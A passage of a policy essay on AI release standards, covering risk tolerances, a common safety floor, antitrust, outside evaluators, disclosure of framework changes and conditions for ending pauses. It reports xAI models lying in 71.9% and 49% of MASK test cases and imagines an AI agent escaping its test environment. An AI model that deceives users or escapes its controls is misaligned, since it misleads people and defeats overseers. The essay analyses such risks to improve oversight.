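The committee that thought accident rates of 1% and 10% per run were equally likely, and that an accident would kill 100 people, estimates R at 5.5 expected deaths per run. Suppose its tolerance, T, is 2, and that laboratories can practice with a harmless substitute that escapes just as easily. The committee could announce in advance that it will allow the real experiment after 22 practice runs without an accident, because its estimate of R should then have fallen to just under 2. It could also announce that an accident in the first practice run would lead to stricter containment, because that should raise the estimate to about 9.2.

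Such a plan records what the committee believed at the start, so critics can later tell whether it relaxed the rule because it learned something or because it got used to the risk. The plan also shows whether any test result would have led the committee to tighten the rule. If none would have, a reassuring result is a poor reason to loosen it.

AI frameworks contain pieces of this. Competitor clauses set conditions for loosening a standard, and Anthropic's 2026 policy also sets one for tightening, which applies if all its relevant rivals turn out to have strong safeguards. But few frameworks specify how much risk these conditions are meant to allow. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. They argue that an explicit tolerance gives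 outsiders a fixed reference for judging whether a standard has weakened.

Even explicit limits need enforcement. In August 2025, xAI adopted its rule against releasing a model that lies in more than half of cases on the MASK test. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a programming model that lied in 71.9% of cases. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. A later xAI model lied in 49% of cases, just under the limit.

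Google's promise to retest after a "material increase in performance" led to another dispute. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing safety tests covered it, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. A rule requiring new tests after any gain of ten points on a named benchmark would have left less room for dispute.

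However, an exact rule can become outdated. When Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's existing hacking test, the test could no longer measure how dangerous the model was. A general rule, such as a requirement to keep risk "acceptable", stays relevant but lets a company reinterpret it. One compromise is an exact condition with an expiry date, after which the stricter rule applies until somebody replaces the test. This gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to keep its tests current. The drawback is that some safe models will have to wait while testers develop new tests.

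Exact limits also invite evasion. As Karnofsky has argued, a strict trigger gives staff a reason to conclude that a model has not reached it, so people with no stake in the release should run the test. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety. If users often find prompts that raise a model's score by 15 points after release, a developer that considers a score of 60 dangerous should act at 45. Koessler and colleagues, however, think limits on risk should inform decisions about AI, not determine them, until risk estimates become more reliable.

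### A common floor

Better conditions at one company don't constrain its competitors, but a common minimum threshold would. Anterola and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for one in July 2026. They propose a minimum that applies to every developer and a shared method of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still adopt a stricter rule.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposal starts by estimating how much expected harm a model adds. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and by the harm of a successful attack. The added harm is the difference between the result for a world with the model and the result for a world without AI. Because the baseline has no AI, a rival's release cannot make a model look safer.

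Most cyberattacks have several stages that must all succeed, so small improvements at each stage multiply. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and each of four stages works half the time. The attacks succeed 6.25% of the time and cause $62.5 million in damage a year. If a model raises each stage's success rate to 60%, the attacks succeed about 13% of the time, and the yearly damage rises by about $67 million.

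Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Ordinary public access through the company's servers has a multiplier of 1, access for selected users has a lower one, and open weights can have a higher one because users can remove the safeguards. If the floor were $100 million a year and the open-weights multiplier were 3, the developer in the example could host the model without extra safeguards, but publishing the weights would add about $200 million and cross the floor.

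The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. The proposal uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A floor set at 0.1% of yearly damage would be $500 million using the proposal's estimate and about $17 million using the FBI figure. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrations, and the evidence is weakest for how much difference the method of release makes. They propose no number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. For automated AI research, they would measure the pace of AI progress instead of harm.

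The three leading companies also disagree about what to measure. As of July, OpenAI's High threshold for hacking and Google DeepMind's only hacking threshold described roughly the same harm, so a common minimum seemed feasible at that level. Anthropic had dropped hacking from its thresholds in February. Neither rival had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, which is for more severe harm and which OpenAI applied to Astra in September.

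A floor could also lead careful companies to lower their standards. Suppose five companies have standards of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where higher is safer, and a regulator sets a floor of 5. The two lowest standards rise by a total of 4 points, but if the other three companies relax to the floor, their standards fall by a total of 9. Microsoft did something like this when it replaced its six-month review schedule with the twelve months that the EU's code allows. The floor may still be worthwhile if most of the danger comes from the least careful company, whose standard rises from 2 to 5. This is most likely for open weights, since one careless release is enough to create the danger.

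Another objection is that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define good standards. Gallagher attributes this argument to the policy writer Dean Ball, who therefore sees the flexibility of SB 53 as a strength. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical details but thinks the companies shouldn't either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this arrangement for AI, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to set standards for achieving them. These bodies could themselves race to offer the easiest standard, so much would depend on how strictly the government licensed them.

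A regulator could probably set a first minimum standard well above each company's current framework by requiring what some rival has already promised. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18% and the best one, Anthropic's, 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. These scores measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do.

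### Limits on total risk

Even with a floor, total risk can climb if each release has to justify only the risk it adds. The release rule allows a release if the risk it adds, R − B, is at most T. A second condition, R ≤ L, would cap total risk at a level that does not change when rivals release. In the earlier example, two developers with a tolerance of 2 took turns raising the expected harm from 2 to 20 over ten releases. With L = 6, they would have had to stop after three releases.

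Nobody has imposed such a limit on AI developers. The closest attempts are partial, such as Anthropic's duty to acknowledge when a model's total risk is significant and OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021. In biology, Casagrande called for a limit on how risky research could be at each level of containment, but the P3CO framework did not include one.

The main problem arises when a reckless developer exceeds the limit first. If an unguarded open-weight model causes 7 units of harm by itself, the second condition bars every later model that leaves this harm in place, including a well-guarded one that adds none. Careful developers lose their market because of a rival's behavior, and the reckless model stays in use. The limit therefore makes more sense as a government rule than as one a company imposes on itself, because a government can also act against the first release. But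 even a government can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

Governments would also have to decide who gets to use the allowance. Giving it to whoever releases first would encourage developers to rush, and dividing it equally among developers would encourage companies to create subsidiaries to claim more shares. An auction would favor the richest companies, but it would at least make them pay for the risk they impose.

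### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies might try to agree on limits among themselves instead of waiting for a government. However, antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

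Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Agreements between competitors deserve legal scrutiny. Suppose the largest developers agreed that every new model needed $20 million of safety tests. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but the rule might keep a small competitor out of the market, and the large companies could then raise their prices. An agreement to share information about a dangerous flaw carries much less of this risk than an agreement about when to release models.

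If a government or an independent standards body imposes the rule, companies don't have to agree with one another, which avoids much of the problem. They may still lobby for a rule that suits them. A company can also announce its own limit and hope that others follow, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait, but it is at a disadvantage until they do.

### Outside approval and the original standard

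People who are getting used to a danger cannot easily notice that this is happening, so someone else should have to approve any loosening of the rules. If a company wrongly accepts 10% of unjustified changes, and a reviewer independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, only 1% of those changes get past both. But a reviewer who sees only the company's evidence may repeat its mistake every time, which would leave the figure at 10%.

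Outside assessors who work inside the companies can see more than that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

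Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can punish a bank, but METR is a nonprofit whose main power is to publish what it finds. Its reports can change decisions, particularly when customers, investors and lawmakers read them, but a report published after a release cannot prevent it. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as check them, and point out that manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety under food and drug regulation.

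P3CO's reviewers had more influence because they advised on projects before funding, but they could review only the projects that the funding agency referred to them. An approval rule for AI should therefore require a company to send the reviewer every proposed loosening of its release threshold, not just those the company considers important.

Outside approval takes time, and a company may have to keep a bad rule while it waits. Reviewers can also get used to a danger, or come to depend on the company that pays them, as the auditors under the White House accord may. Replacing reviewers every few years would help with both of these problems, though new reviewers would know less about the company.

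Outsiders can approve many small changes that add up to a large one, so periodic reviews should compare the current rule with the original. For example, if a limit rises by 20% at each review and any total change above 50% requires a new justification, the company would have to provide one at the third review, when the limit would be 73% above its starting point. SB 53 and the EU's code both call for regular reviews, but a company that compares its framework only with last year's version can meet a yearly schedule and still gradually move far from the original.

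Comparing a current rule with the original standard doesn't have to bind anyone to the original, which may have been wrong. The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, for example, would be a poor guide to ordinary laboratory work today. But the people who changed the standard would have to justify the total change, which the NIH could have done for K-12 bacteria and NASA could not have done for its damaged O-rings.

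### A duty to list every change

Outside approval and comparison with the original both depend on knowing what has changed. California requires a justification for a material change and the EU requires the updated document, but Zhu points out that neither requires the developer to list each changed commitment. A company can therefore explain why it revised its framework without mentioning that it removed a commitment.

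Zhu examined material changes at companies that published some account of their revisions. For 64% of these changes, a reader could not have learned from the account what had changed and in which direction. Changelogs were not clearly more informative than blog posts. The number of separate items a company listed seemed to matter more than the format.

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps. The first, from Vaughan's work on Challenger, is that specialists each see only their own part of an organization, so nobody sees how the small changes add up. That would leave gaps in the public account, but no more often for unfavorable changes than for favorable ones. The second is that organizations present themselves to outsiders differently from how they operate internally, which would make them less open about unfavorable changes. The second explanation fits better because companies disclosed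 weakenings less often than strengthenings, though neither establishes that anyone meant to mislead.

Anthropic has done the most to solve the problem, by marking every edit to its voluntary policy since version 2.2. In the revision that Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked copy showed all five material changes, while the company's changelog and version history omitted two of them or described them only vaguely. But the marks do not show which edits matter or whether they strengthen the policy, so readers have to pick out the important changes from the corrections of wording.

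Companies would also have to preserve old versions. Developers replaced nine of the files in Zhu's collection with changed text under the same address or version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. Anthropic's separate compliance document has an itemized changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the listed changes.

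Listing every change takes less work than the other remedies, since the company already knows what it edited. But it may encourage vague promises, because a company that has to report the removal of each specific commitment can avoid embarrassment by making fewer of them. A duty to list changes therefore works best alongside minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

### Pauses that begin with a way to end

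A pause is often the best response to an alarming event because it gives people time to learn what happened. But if the pause has no clear end, whoever is in charge when concern fades decides whether to restart. Officials or companies could instead state on the first day what evidence would end the pause, who will judge that evidence and what happens if it never arrives.

After an AI agent escapes from its test environment, for example, a company could promise not to resume until outside testers have run 300 realistic escape attempts and all have failed. By the rule of three, that would put the plausible rate of escape in similar conditions below about 1%. The company would also have to say in advance what happens if an attempt succeeds. Otherwise it could fix that weakness and repeat the tests until it passed by luck.

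Neither the US funding pause of 2014 nor the AI companies' four pauses in 2026 began with conditions of this kind.

Conditions written on the first day of a crisis will probably reflect that crisis. In 2014, officials might have demanded better handling of anthrax, which would have done little to make a transmissible flu virus safer. Officials could reduce this problem by naming the judge immediately and giving that person a month to set the conditions, before anyone has seen the new evidence.

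Strict conditions for resuming may also make companies reluctant to pause. A company that can decide when to resume might pause after eight of ten incidents, for two weeks each time, or 16 weeks in all. If it needed an outsider's permission to resume, it might pause after only three, for five weeks each time, or 15 weeks in all, so the stricter rule would slightly reduce the total time paused. A legal duty to pause after certain kinds of incident would remove the choice of whether to pause, but it would give companies a new reason to classify incidents as minor, so an outsider would have to classify them.

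OSTP missed its 2025 deadline for a new pathogen policy by almost eleven months, while suspended projects waited. A missed deadline benefits those who want to resume the work if the pause then ends automatically, and those who oppose the work if the pause continues. Whichever default a government chooses, it should make the people who would lose from a missed deadline responsible for meeting it.
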